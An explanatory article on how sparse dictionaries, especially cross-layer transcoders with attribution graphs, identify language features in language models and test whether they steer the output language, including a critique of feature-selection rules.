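# Language features in sparse dictionaries of language models: how cross-layer transcoders find them and whether they control the output language

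## Language models, sparse dictionaries and the choice of output language

A language model is a neural network that continues text one small piece at a time. Large models learn from text in many languages, and a single network can write in all of them, so something in the network must determine the language of each piece it adds. This mechanism is learned during training, not written by a programmer. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability (the study of how trained networks compute their outputs) have been trying to find where it is in the network's weights.

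One of their main tools is the sparse dictionary, a second, simpler network that breaks a model's internal activity into a very large number of learned units, or features, only a few of which are active at any moment. Features that are active almost only on text in one language, such as French, Korean or Thai, are called language features, whatever effect they have on the model. Sparse dictionary designs include the sparse autoencoder, the transcoder, and the cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature that reads from one layer of the model can write to that layer and all later ones.

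### One prompt, step by step

The prompt *Le contraire de 'petit' est* means "the opposite of 'small' is", and a good continuation is *grand*. To produce it, a model has to get both the meaning (large) and the language (French) right, and it can get one right without the other. For example, *big* has the right meaning but is in English, while *rouge* ("red") is a French word with the wrong meaning.

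Before a language model processes text, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which may be whole words, fragments or single characters. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in October 2024, *contraire* takes more than one token, as Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) noted in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Text in other scripts can be split even more finely. In the small model that Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied in *Towards Monosemanticity*, a single Arabic letter can take two tokens.

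Each token then becomes a vector, a long list of numbers, and this vector is the start of the residual stream at that token's position. A transformer, the architecture behind these models, is a stack of layers, and each layer changes the stream in two ways. Attention brings in information from earlier positions. The MLP, the feed-forward part of the layer, then works on each position by itself. Both add their result to what is already there. In the notation of Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, for layer $l$, token position $t$ and attention heads $h$:

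$$x_{\text{mid}}^{(l,t)} = x_{\text{pre}}^{(l,t)} + \sum_h \text{attn}^{(l,h)}\big(x_{\text{pre}}^{(l,t)};\, x_{\text{pre}}^{(l,1:t)}\big)$$

$$x_{\text{pre}}^{(l+1,t)} = x_{\text{mid}}^{(l,t)} + \text{MLP}^{(l)}\big(x_{\text{mid}}^{(l,t)}\big)$$

Every step is an addition, so the residual stream at any depth is the starting vector plus everything the earlier layers added. It is therefore sensible to ask how much one component contributed.

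In the example, the stream at the last position begins as little more than the word *est*. Attention has to bring in the information that the sentence mentions smallness, that the next word should be an opposite, and that the text is in French. MLPs turn this information into something like "large, in French". After the last layer, a matrix converts the stream at that position into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. *Grand*, *big* and 大 are all scored in the same list. The output has no separate entry for the language, so the model writes French when French tokens have the highest logits at one position after another.

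Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku three prompts with this meaning, in English, French and Chinese, and found largely separate features for the meaning and the language. Features for smallness and for opposites were mostly common to all three prompts, while other features tracked the language, for instance by responding to an opening quotation mark in French text. Of the 27 features in the groups they labelled multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 were important enough to be kept in the simplified diagrams of all three. They estimate that the method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and the published cases come from that quarter.

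### Prompt language, output language and competence

Language models usually answer in the language of the prompt. When French text has a French continuation, a unit that detects French input and a unit that pushes the model towards French output are active on the same tokens. Distinguishing them requires cases where the input and output languages differ.

Sometimes a model is meant to answer in a different language from the prompt. Anthropic's developer documentation gives the sample instruction "Always respond in French, regardless of the language the user writes in", followed by a question in English about resetting a password. Translation requests also call for output in another language. Other cases are failures. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, mention that LLaMA-2, a mostly English model from Meta, tends to answer Chinese questions in English. Marchisio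 and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs*, collected such failures systematically and sorted them by whether the wrong language appeared in the whole answer, a few lines or a stray word. They also distinguished implicit requests, where a user writes in Arabic and expects an Arabic answer, from explicit ones, where a user writes in English and asks for an answer in Arabic. At the time, even the strongest models they tested could not consistently follow explicit requests.

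Competence, the ability to write a language well, is a third thing. Anthropic's *Multilingual Support* lists Claude 3.5 Haiku's test scores by language: 81.5% in English, 77.7% in French and 37.6% in Yoruba. These scores cover knowledge and comprehension as well as writing, so they are only a rough proxy for competence, but they show how far ability can vary within one model. They do not measure which language the model picks, since a model could answer every Yoruba question in Yoruba and get most of them wrong. The usual measure of language choice, in turn, does not measure competence. *Large Language Models are Easily Confused* (2024) gives the formula for this measure, the line-level pass rate of Marchisio and colleagues, which is the share of answers in which every line is in the desired language. If the user wanted French, a nonsensical answer in French would pass.

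The distinction matters most when researchers alter a model. Tang and colleagues switched off the neurons they had linked to Simplified Chinese in the largest LLaMA-2 model and asked it, in Simplified Chinese, to describe the view from the top of Everest. The answer mixed Traditional Chinese characters with English phrases. On a wider set of Chinese questions, the average quality rating (from GPT-4, on a scale of 1 to 10) fell from 4.30 to 2.46. The model probably lost some of its tendency to answer in Simplified Chinese and some of its ability to use the language, but a quality rating can't separate the two effects.

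### Why neurons are poor units, and what replaces them

In this literature, a neuron is one entry in the hidden vector that an MLP computes between its input and its output. Neurons are the obvious units to inspect because the network is already divided into them, but many have no single clear meaning. Bricken and colleagues describe a neuron in their one-layer model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Someone who had examined it only on Korean text would have mislabelled it a Korean neuron.

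The leading explanation is superposition. A network has more things to represent than it has neurons, so it represents each with its own combination of neurons, and each neuron takes part in many combinations. This works as long as few of the things occur together. Languages suit this scheme well because most text is in one language at a time, so two languages that share a neuron will rarely be confused. Bricken and colleagues' dictionary contained a clear feature for Arabic script, but the neuron whose activity followed that feature most closely responded to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic script was a small part, so anyone inspecting the model neuron by neuron would have missed the feature.

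A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover the combinations. It takes an activation vector $x$ from the model, for example the residual stream at one token, computes a much longer vector $f(x)$ of feature activations, and rebuilds $x$ from them. In the form that Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025) use in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, the encoder and decoder are

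$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

and training adjusts the weights to make this quantity small:

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_1$$

Each row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ is the direction that one feature reads from the activation vector. If the vector points far enough along that direction, the feature becomes active; otherwise ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, keeps it at zero. The matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that the feature adds to the reconstruction, scaled by how active the feature is. The first term of the training objective penalizes poor reconstruction and the second penalizes activity, so minimizing their sum favors rebuilding each vector from a few features. The constant $\lambda$ sets the relative weight of the two terms. Some SAEs drop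 the activity penalty and keep only the $K$ most active features for each vector.

Bricken and colleagues decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into as many as 131,072 features, training on 8 billion activation vectors. In *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026) put current SAEs at hundreds of thousands to millions of features. That is too many to read through, so studies of language features need a score to pick out candidates.

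A per-layer transcoder has the same encoder and decoder as an SAE and differs only in its training target. An SAE is trained to reconstruct its input, whereas a transcoder is trained to predict an MLP's output from that MLP's input. Its reconstruction term is therefore $\lVert \text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x) \rVert_2^2$, where $\text{TC}(x)$ is the transcoder's prediction. An SAE feature describes part of the model's state at one point, while a transcoder feature approximates part of how the layer computes what it adds to the residual stream. This makes transcoders more useful for studying how "this text is French" turns into a French word. Their features also seem about as easy to interpret as an SAE's. Dunefsky and colleagues examined 50 random features from a transcoder and 50 from an SAE, both trained on the same layer of a 410-million-parameter model, without knowing which feature came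 from which. They found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder's features and 38 of the SAE's.

### Earlier searches for language units

Researchers first looked for language units among neurons, in models that are small or old by current standards, so the early figures are mainly of historical interest. Gurnee and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, found neurons that respond to French in Pythia, a family of open research models. Holding one such neuron at zero raised the prediction error on French text by 8% in the 70-million-parameter model, but by only 0.2% in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. The larger model may spread its handling of French over more units, but these two numbers alone don't establish that.

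In 2024 two groups moved from single neurons to sets of them. Tang and colleagues chose neurons that were active mainly in one or two languages. They found them mostly in the bottom and top layers, and reported that switching them on or off could steer the output language. Kojima, Okimura and colleagues (2024), in *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models*, identified neurons for six languages, again mostly in the first and last few layers, with under 5% overlap between any two languages. They then fixed 2,000 neurons at values typical of a target language, had the model generate 100 texts without a prompt, and used a language classifier to count how many were in that language. In XGLM-564M, a small multilingual model, the share of texts classified as German rose from 0% to 95%, and the average over the six languages rose from 9.3% to 88.3%. In the 7-billion-parameter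 Llama-2 the average rose only from 14.5% to 35.7%. Text in the target language was not always competent. For example, the paper's Spanish sample is a list of South American countries that includes Paraguay three times.

Researchers found script and language features in the first sparse dictionaries almost incidentally. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues chose Arabic script and Hebrew as test cases because a computer can recognise both from their characters. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which their Arabic feature was active. The feature also responded to Farsi and Urdu, so it tracked the script more than the language.

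Researchers began deliberately searching dictionaries for language features only in 2025. Deng and colleagues did so in models from Google and Meta, across ten languages. Andrylie and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, applied Tang and colleagues' method for selecting neurons to SAE features. Work on neurons also continued, and Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Language Arithmetics*, extended it to 21 languages and newer models. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) introduced the cross-layer design and reports changing the output language through a small set of language features in the final layers. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, then found that Hindi in Latin letters activates almost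 entirely different units from Hindi in its own script, which raises doubt about labelling units by language.

Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023), in *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, examined the smallest Pythia model at many stages of training and found 229 neurons that at some point distinguished German from English with high accuracy. They then disabled each neuron in turn by fixing it at its average value on English text. Disabling most of them had no noticeable effect on how well the model predicted German, but disabling one raised the error by over 10% in the finished model. The test may somewhat understate the importance of the other 228, because many of them lost their accuracy early in training, and disabling neurons one at a time can hide an effect if several do the same job. Still, it shows that a unit can identify a language very well and contribute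 almost nothing to predicting it.

The same doubt applies to dictionary features, perhaps more strongly. An SAE is trained only on activations, not on what the model does with them, so, as Bricken and colleagues warned, its features could in principle reflect patterns in the training text that play no part in the network's function. They tested their Arabic feature with two interventions. Removing it made the model worse at predicting Arabic script, and holding it at its maximum changed the model's output as the label would suggest. But this was one feature in a one-layer model, where a feature's path to the logits is short and nearly linear. The result leaves open whether a feature that fires on French makes the model write French when the model has dozens of layers and several features for every language.

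## How a cross-layer transcoder and its attribution graph work

To learn what a French feature does to a model's output, researchers have to follow its effect through every later layer. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) introduced a method for this in *Circuit Tracing*. They trained a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) on a model, substituted it for the model's MLPs on one prompt at a time, and calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the next token. They recorded these contributions in an attribution graph.

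### Encoder and decoders

A CLT has a separate set of features for each layer of the model. If $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ for one token, the activations of that layer's features are

$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}\big)$$

This is the same encoder as in a per-layer transcoder, but with a different cut-off. JumpReLU sets everything below a learned threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Some versions also add a constant, called a bias, inside the brackets, which makes a feature easier or harder to activate. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026), an open-source library for training CLTs, includes a bias, and so does *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, which uses plain ReLU.

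A feature in a per-layer transcoder has one decoder vector, whereas a CLT feature has one for each layer it can write to. The CLT's prediction of the MLP output at layer $\ell$ adds up what all features at that layer and below write to it:

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Here $W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}$ holds the vectors with which features at layer $\ell'$ write to layer $\ell$. The encoder computes a feature's activation once, and this value scales all of the feature's decoder vectors, but the vectors can point in different directions. A layer 3 feature that activates on French text could write in one direction at layer 3 and in a quite different direction at layer 11. Ameisen and colleagues found that some features write mainly to one or a few layers, others write strongly all the way to the last layer, and most fall in between.

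The extra decoders make a CLT large and compute-intensive to train. In a 16-layer model, a feature at layer 1 has 16 decoder vectors and a feature at layer 16 has one, so the CLT has 136 decoder matrices in total, compared with 16 for a set of per-layer transcoders. Draye and colleagues trained a CLT with 65,536 features per layer on Llama-3.2-1B, a 16-layer model from Meta with about a billion parameters. A CLT of that size has roughly 18 billion decoder weights, and training it took 17 hours on eight H100 GPUs. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT with five million features on Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 takes about 3,800 H100 hours.

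### The training objective

Training adjusts all the encoders and decoders together to make one sum small. With the dead-feature term as *Tracing Multilingual Representations* gives it, the sum is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{\ell} \lVert \hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell} \rVert^2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_{\ell}\sum_i \tanh\!\big(c\,\lVert W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}\rVert\, a_i^{\ell}\big) \;+\; \lambda_{\text{df}} \sum_{\ell}\sum_i \mathrm{ReLU}\big(e^{\tau} - h_i^{\ell}\big)\,\lVert W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}\rVert$$

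The first term is the same reconstruction error as a per-layer transcoder's, summed over the layers, where $y^{\ell}$ is the real MLP output at layer $\ell$. Because each layer has its own target, the CLT has to match every MLP's output, not just approximate the final output.

The tanh term keeps the number of active features small. Tanh is zero at zero, rises, and levels off at 1, so a very active feature adds little more to the penalty than a moderately active one. The penalty is therefore close to a count of active features, whereas the penalty in a basic SAE keeps growing with the activation. Inside the tanh, each activation is multiplied by the norm of the feature's concatenated decoder vectors. Without this factor, training could lower the penalty by halving every activation and doubling every decoder vector, which would leave the reconstruction unchanged.

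The last term deals with dead features, which never become active on any text. Because they add nothing to the reconstruction, the other terms do little or nothing to improve them. Here $h_i^{\ell}$ is the feature's pre-activation, its value before the cut-off. When it is below $e^{\tau}$, the term is positive and grows with the shortfall, so training pushes the pre-activation up. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, in a joint replication across five organisations, found that such a term can help but can also keep features active that contribute nothing meaningful. The existence of an active language feature is therefore weak evidence that the reconstruction depends on it.

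Which languages get their own features depends on the text that supplies the activations, because the training objective doesn't refer to languages. A CLT trained mostly on English would describe English in more detail than Arabic, so *Tracing Multilingual Representations* sampled activations evenly from its five languages.

### Why writing to later layers shortens the graph

Suppose a model detects at layer 5 that a text is in French, and the MLPs at layers 6, 7 and 8 each strengthen that signal. A per-layer transcoder at layer 5 can account only for what the layer-5 MLP adds. Layers 6, 7 and 8 then need their own French features, each reading the output of the earlier ones, so the graph contains a chain of near-duplicates. In a CLT, the layer-5 feature has decoder vectors for all four layers, so it can account for the whole build-up alone. A layer-9 feature that uses the signal is then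 linked directly to the layer-5 feature in the graph.

Repetition of this kind seems to be common. In many models the residual stream grows in size from layer to layer, so a constant signal would become weaker relative to the rest, and later layers have to keep amplifying any signal the model still uses. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of the prompt *Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:*, which a model should complete with *Denmark*. With per-layer transcoders, the graph contained a seven-step path consisting entirely of Copenhagen features. The CLT reduced them all to features in layer 1. On a capital-city analogy, the average path from an input token to the output had 2.3 steps with a CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders.

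Shorter paths are easier to read, and a missing feature is less likely to interrupt them. If a dictionary lacks one feature in a chain of seven, a researcher can't trace the path back past the gap. The drawback of shorter paths is that a single step in the graph may stand for several steps in the model.

Researchers have looked for ways to get the same benefit with less compute. In tests on GPT-2, a small, old OpenAI model, Lindsey and colleagues gave per-layer transcoders an extra linear connection from input to output, which in principle lets a feature's effect carry over to later layers. This lowered the reconstruction error but did not make the graphs clearly better. CLTs generally beat per-layer transcoders even with roughly the same number of parameters, though not dramatically.

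### The local replacement model

The simplest way to use a trained CLT is to replace every MLP with it and run the model. But each layer's prediction is slightly off, so the next layer starts from a slightly wrong residual stream, and the errors build up. Even the largest CLT that Ameisen and colleagues trained for an 18-layer research model matched the original model's most likely next token on only half of their test prompts.

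They therefore build a version for one prompt at a time, the local replacement model. They first run the original model on the prompt and record what happens inside it. Then they replace each MLP with the CLT's prediction and add an error term at every layer and token position, equal to whatever the prediction missed:

$$\varepsilon^{\ell} = y^{\ell} - \hat{y}^{\ell}$$

The error terms are constants. Adding them gives every layer exactly the residual stream it had in the original run, so the logits are identical.

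The remaining step is to freeze the attention patterns and the normalisation divisors at their recorded values. An attention pattern sets how strongly each position draws on each earlier one. An attention head computes this pattern nonlinearly from the residual stream, but once the pattern is fixed, the head only copies information between positions through a fixed matrix. The normalisation before each attention and MLP block divides the residual stream by a measure of the stream's size, and freezing makes this divisor a constant.

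The CLT replaces the MLPs, so there are only additions and multiplications by constants between one feature's output and another's input. If an early feature's activation doubles, its direct contribution to a later feature's pre-activation also doubles. The only nonlinearity left is the cut-off inside each feature.

The local replacement model always produces the original output because its error terms correct any difference. This match is therefore not evidence that the original model computes its answer the way the CLT does. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point but can differ from it elsewhere.

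### The attribution formula

The graph has four kinds of nodes: token embeddings, active features, error terms and output logits. Embeddings and error terms have no incoming edges. An edge from a source feature $s$, at layer $\ell_s$ and position $c_s$, to a target feature $t$, at layer $\ell_t$ and position $c_t$, has the value

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \big(W_{\text{dec},s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}\big)^{\!\top} J_{c_s,\ell \to c_t,\ell_t}\; W_{\text{enc},t}^{\ell_t}$$

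The factor $a_s$ is the source feature's activation on this prompt. Each decoder vector of $s$ is what the feature writes at one layer, and the matrix $J$ describes how the frozen model carries it to the target's layer and position. The encoder vector of $t$ is the direction the target reads. The sum runs over every layer that the source writes to before the target reads. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) needs no sum because it uses per-layer transcoders, in which each feature has only one decoder vector. *Tracing Multilingual Representations* omits $a_s$, so its sum gives the contribution per unit of activation.

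The matrix $J$ can be written as the sum of the effects of all the routes information can take through the layers. At each layer, information can either stay at its position in the residual stream, which leaves it unchanged, or move to a later position through an attention head, which multiplies it by the attention weight and by the head's fixed matrix. Multiplying the steps along a route gives that route's effect. In practice, the routes don't have to be listed, because one backward pass through the frozen model, the same operation that computes gradients in training, gives the contributions of all earlier nodes to one target.

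A target's incoming edges and its bias add up exactly to its pre-activation. The activation can't be broken down this way because of the cut-off. *DifFRACT* (2026), which adapts the method to image-generating diffusion models, gives this as one reason to break down the pre-activation instead. Another is that the pre-activation remains informative when the feature is off.

### A worked example

Take the prompt *Le contraire de 'petit' est* again, with invented numbers. An early feature for French words is active on *contraire* with activation 3. A late French feature, at the last position, reads from it with a total weight of 0.3. The embedding of *petit* adds 0.4, and the late feature's bias is −0.5. Nothing else contributes. With plain ReLU as the cut-off, the late feature's value is

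$$3 \times 0.3 + 0.4 - 0.5 = 0.8$$

Without the early feature's contribution of 0.9, the pre-activation is $0.4 - 0.5 = -0.1$, so the late feature is off. Its activation falls by 0.8 rather than 0.9 because it cannot go below zero. Removing the contribution of *petit* instead would leave the late feature active at 0.4. Of these two inputs, only the early feature is necessary for the late feature to be active on this prompt.

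The weight of 0.3 is a total over layers. If 0.15 of it came from the early feature's write at layer 6 and the rest from other layers, blocking only the layer-6 write would remove 0.45 from the late feature's input and leave that feature active at 0.35. An experiment on a cross-layer feature can therefore underestimate the feature's effect if it covers too few of the layers the feature writes to.

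These predictions hold only while attention stays frozen. In the real model, removing the early feature changes the residual stream, which shifts the normalisation and may cause later heads to attend to different words. If attention to *petit* rose by half, the contribution from *petit* would grow from 0.4 to 0.6, and the late feature would stay on at 0.1.

Freezing attention also hides why a head attended to a particular word. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this with a text that mentions *Aunt Sally* and later breaks off after *Aunt*. The graph correctly links the prediction *Sally* to the earlier *Sally*, but omits that attention went to that word because *Aunt* came before it. The same problem could affect graphs of language choice. If a model produces French because some heads attend to words that reveal the language of the text, a graph would show the French information reaching the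 last position but not why the heads attended to those words. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, now hosts a separate tool whose graphs also trace attention.

### Pruning

About a hundred features are active at each token position, and even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Most of these edges matter very little, so researchers prune the graph before reading it.

The pruning method of Ameisen and colleagues starts by dropping the signs of the edges and rescaling them so that each node's incoming edges add up to 1. In the example, the early French feature then supplies $0.9/1.3$, or 69%, of the late feature's input, and the embedding of *petit* supplies the other 31%. The strength of a longer path is the product of its edges. If the late feature supplied half of the input to the logit for *grand*, the early feature's influence on *grand* along this path would be $0.69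 \times 0.5$, or about 35%. With the rescaled edges in a matrix $N$, this formula adds up paths of every length:

$$B = N + N^2 + N^3 + \dots = (I - N)^{-1} - I$$

The algorithm ranks nodes by their total influence on the output tokens, weighted by each token's probability, and keeps the highest-ranked ones until they cover 80% of the influence. It then does the same for edges, with a threshold of 98%. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and about one edge in 500. Ameisen and colleagues say that they chose the thresholds by hand and that the choice is arbitrary. The node threshold has a large effect on the size of the graph. For one prompt that ends in an acronym, the graph had 236 nodes at a threshold of 95%, 55 at 80% and 27 at 70%. *Tracing Multilingual Representations* and *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) both use 80% for nodes and 95% for edges.

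Because the ranking ignores signs, a feature that strongly suppresses *grand* can rank as high as one that promotes it, and a researcher needs the original edge values to tell them apart. A more serious gap is that the graph contains only active features by default. If a model writes French partly because French features keep English ones from becoming active, those English features will be missing from the graph of a French prompt. A researcher who suspects this can add particular inactive features by hand, or compare two prompts and look at features that are active in only one.

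Researchers must still interpret the features that remain after pruning. They label each feature based on the texts on which it is most active and the tokens it promotes, then group features that seem to do the same job into what Ameisen and colleagues call supernodes. A box marked "French" in a published diagram is usually a supernode, so it reflects researchers' judgment about which features belong together.

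### The circuit-tracer tool

Anthropic did not release the code it used to train its own CLTs, but Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) describe *circuit-tracer*, an open Python library that computes, displays and edits attribution graphs for open models. The library doesn't train dictionaries, so users have to supply their own or pick from a list of existing ones. At publication, the list included CLTs for Gemma-2 2B and a 1-billion-parameter Llama, and per-layer transcoders for Alibaba's Qwen-3 models of up to 14 billion parameters. A more recent list, on the library's PyPI page, adds a CLT for OpenAI's 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS and per-layer transcoders for Gemma-3 models of up to 27 billion parameters. For some of the smaller models, Neuronpedia offers the same functions in a browser, without programming.

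Given a prompt, the library works backwards from the ten most likely next tokens, or fewer if those already cover 95% of the probability. The user can then set the pruning thresholds, inspect and label features, and combine them into supernodes. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) used the library with a limit of 7,500 feature nodes and reports run times from a few seconds for the smallest Qwen-3 model to a minute or two for the 14-billion-parameter one.

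To make an edit, the user specifies a layer, a token position, a feature number and the activation that feature should have. The library runs the model with that change and returns the new logits and the new activations of the other features. The user can combine several edits in one run, switching some features off and others on, and can keep the edits in place while the model generates a longer text. Hanna and colleagues demonstrate such edits with a CLT on Gemma-2 2B and the prompt *Fact: The state containing Dallas has its capital in*. Before the edits, the model gave *Austin* a probability of 44%. They multiplied the activations of features for Texas by −4 and set features for California to ten times their values on a similar prompt about Oakland. *Sacramento* became the most likely continuation at 30%, and *Austin* fell to 9%.

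Setting a feature to zero removes its contribution, while setting it to a negative value adds the reverse of its usual vector. In the worked example, zero takes the late feature to −0.1, and −4 times the original activation takes it to −3.7. The late feature is off in both cases, but the reversed vector also affects every other feature and logit that reads the same direction. Ameisen and colleagues often needed negative values to change a model's output noticeably. They suspect this is because their edits capture only part of each mechanism. If the output changes only under such a strong edit, we know that the direction can influence the model, but not how much the feature's normal activity contributes.

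Adding a cross-layer feature's decoder vector at every layer while the model runs can count its effect twice, because the change at layer 2 may already cause part of the change at layer 3. Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with a method they call constrained patching. They compute the edited MLP outputs in advance for a chosen range of layers and hold them fixed, so the model responds to the edit only after that range. The alternative, iterative patching, recomputes the features inside the range as they react to the edit, which captures more of the edit's effects but lets reconstruction errors build up. Circuit-tracer offers both methods and uses iterative patching by default.

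With constrained patching and frozen attention, some results are nearly certain in advance. If a researcher removes the early French feature and holds the edit up to the layer where the late French feature reads its input, the late feature will fall by the amount on the edge between them, because both numbers come from the same weights. A real test has to check whether the features that depend on the late French feature also weaken, and whether *grand* loses probability to *big*.

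## What counts as a language feature

The features in a sparse dictionary come without labels. The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) that *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* describes for a 12-layer model has 24,576 features per layer, or almost 300,000 in all. To pick out the French ones, researchers use a selection rule, which scores or labels each feature based on where it is active when the model processes text in known languages.

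Rules for identifying language features often select different features, and mistakes in the selection affect every later experiment. If the "French" group contains features that detect single French words, removing the group will damage the model's French but show little about how the model chooses a language. The same experiment will understate the effect of French features if the group leaves out ones that matter.

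### Counting sequences

*Tracing Multilingual Representations* uses text in English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, cut into sequences of 16 tokens. A feature counts as active on a sequence if it is active on at least one of the 16. If $A_l(f)$ is the number of sequences in language $l$ on which feature $f$ is active, that language's share of the feature's activity is

$$p_l(f) = \frac{A_l(f)}{\sum_{l'} A_{l'}(f)}$$

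and the feature's multilingual score is the entropy of these shares:

$$H(f) = -\sum_{l=1}^{5} p_l(f)\,\log p_l(f)$$

Entropy is zero when all the activity falls in one language and reaches its maximum, $\log 5$, when all five languages have equal shares. Dividing by $\log 5$ gives a normalised entropy between 0 and 1. The researchers compute this score on a general sample of 600,000 sequences and again on the 100 sequences where the feature is most active. The top-100 score is usually lower, presumably because a feature's strongest activations fit its main meaning better than its weak ones.

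A low entropy says that a feature favours some language, but not which one, or how low is low enough. The revised version of the paper therefore adds a label rule. Let $\text{freq}(f)$ be the share of all tokens, in any language, on which the feature is active, and let $P(l \mid f)$ be the share of its active sequences that are in language $l$. A feature is French if

$$\text{freq}(f) \ge 0.03 \quad\text{and}\quad P(\text{French} \mid f) \ge 0.5$$

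The 3% condition is stricter than it looks because it counts tokens from all languages together. When five languages supply equal amounts of text, a feature that is active only on French has to be active on 15% of French tokens to reach 3% overall. How strict the condition is also depends on the mix of languages. In text that is 90% English and 2.5% French, a feature that is active on every French token and on nothing else reaches only 2.5% and gets no label. Sampling the languages evenly, as the researchers did to train their CLTs, avoids this problem.

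### One feature, two counts

Suppose the five languages supply equal amounts of text and a feature is active on 60% of French tokens and 2% of tokens in each other language. Most people would call this a French feature. Counted by token, French has

$$\frac{0.60}{0.60 + 4 \times 0.02} = 0.88$$

of the activity. To count by 16-token sequence, we need the chance that the feature is active at least once in 16 tries. If each token is independent of the others, this is

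$$1 - 0.40^{16} \approx 1.00 \ \text{for French}, \qquad 1 - 0.98^{16} \approx 0.28 \ \text{for each other language.}$$

| Unit | Active in French | Active in each other language | French share | Normalised entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | 60% | 2% | 88% | 0.33 |
| 16-token sequence | nearly 100% | 28% | 48% | 0.88 |

Counting by sequence gives a German sequence with one stray activation the same weight as a French sequence with ten. The French share falls just below half, so the feature is not labeled French, and its entropy of 0.88 would classify it as multilingual.

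The label rule can even rank features in the wrong order. Another feature is active on 15% of French tokens and 1% of tokens elsewhere. French accounts for 79% of its activity by token, a smaller share than for the feature above. But it is active on 93% of French sequences and 15% of the others, so its French share by sequence is 61%. Its overall frequency is 3.8%, and it gets the label. The outcome depends on how often a feature activates on tokens in the other languages. Even a feature that is active in every French sequence gets the label only if that rate stays below about 1.8%.

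Sequence length also affects whether a feature gets the label. The 60% feature would have a French share of 63% with 8-token sequences, enough to get the label, but 31% with 40-token sequences.

Assuming that tokens are independent is unfavourable to the rule. In real text, stray activations probably cluster, for instance where a German article quotes a French sentence, so they affect fewer sequences. If the 2% came entirely from sequences in which every token activated the feature, only 2% of the non-French sequences would count, and the French share would be 93%. The same token frequencies can therefore give a French share between about 48% and 93%, depending on how the stray activations are distributed across sequences.

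### Counting strength

Deng and colleagues measure how strongly a feature is active instead of how often. Let $\mu_s^l$ be the mean activation of feature $s$ over all tokens in language $l$, including the tokens where it is zero. With $K$ languages, the monolinguality score for language $L$ is

$$\nu_s^L = \mu_s^L - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{l \ne L} \mu_s^l$$

They compute it on the first 100 sentences of a set in which every sentence appears in all ten languages, so the topics are the same in each language. In ordinary web text, French pages are more often about France, so a feature for French politics could look like a feature for French. However, the rule needs parallel text, which is scarce for many languages.

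For each language and layer, Deng and colleagues rank all features by $\nu$ and take the top one or two, with no fixed cut-off for the score. Their best features scored far above a randomly chosen one, and for most languages the top feature scored well above the next. But because the rule always selects a feature, it would return a "Thai feature" even for a layer where no feature is really specific to Thai.

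Another weakness is that $\nu$ depends on the scale of the activations. Suppose the 60% feature has an activation of 5 whenever it is active. Its mean is 3.0 on French and 0.1 elsewhere, so $\nu$ is 2.9. Suppose a second feature has an activation of 50 on 10% of French tokens and on 4% of tokens in every other language. Its means are 5.0 and 2.0, so $\nu$ is 3.0. The second feature therefore ranks higher, although it is much less specific to French.

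### Counting tokens

The method in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* is called SAE-LAPE, after the "language activation probability entropy" that Tang and colleagues devised for neurons. It uses the share of tokens in language $k$ on which feature $j$ is active, $p_j^k$. The researchers rescale these shares to add up to 1 and take the entropy:

$$p_j'^{\,k} = \frac{p_j^k}{\sum_{m} p_j^m}, \qquad \text{LAPE}_j = -\sum_k p_j'^{\,k} \ln p_j'^{\,k}$$

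A language feature must meet three further conditions. It must be active on more than 10% of the tokens and in at least 98% of the text examples of at least one language. The researchers then assign it to every language in which its token frequency is at least half its highest frequency in any language. They keep only the features assigned to a single language and count those assigned to several separately.

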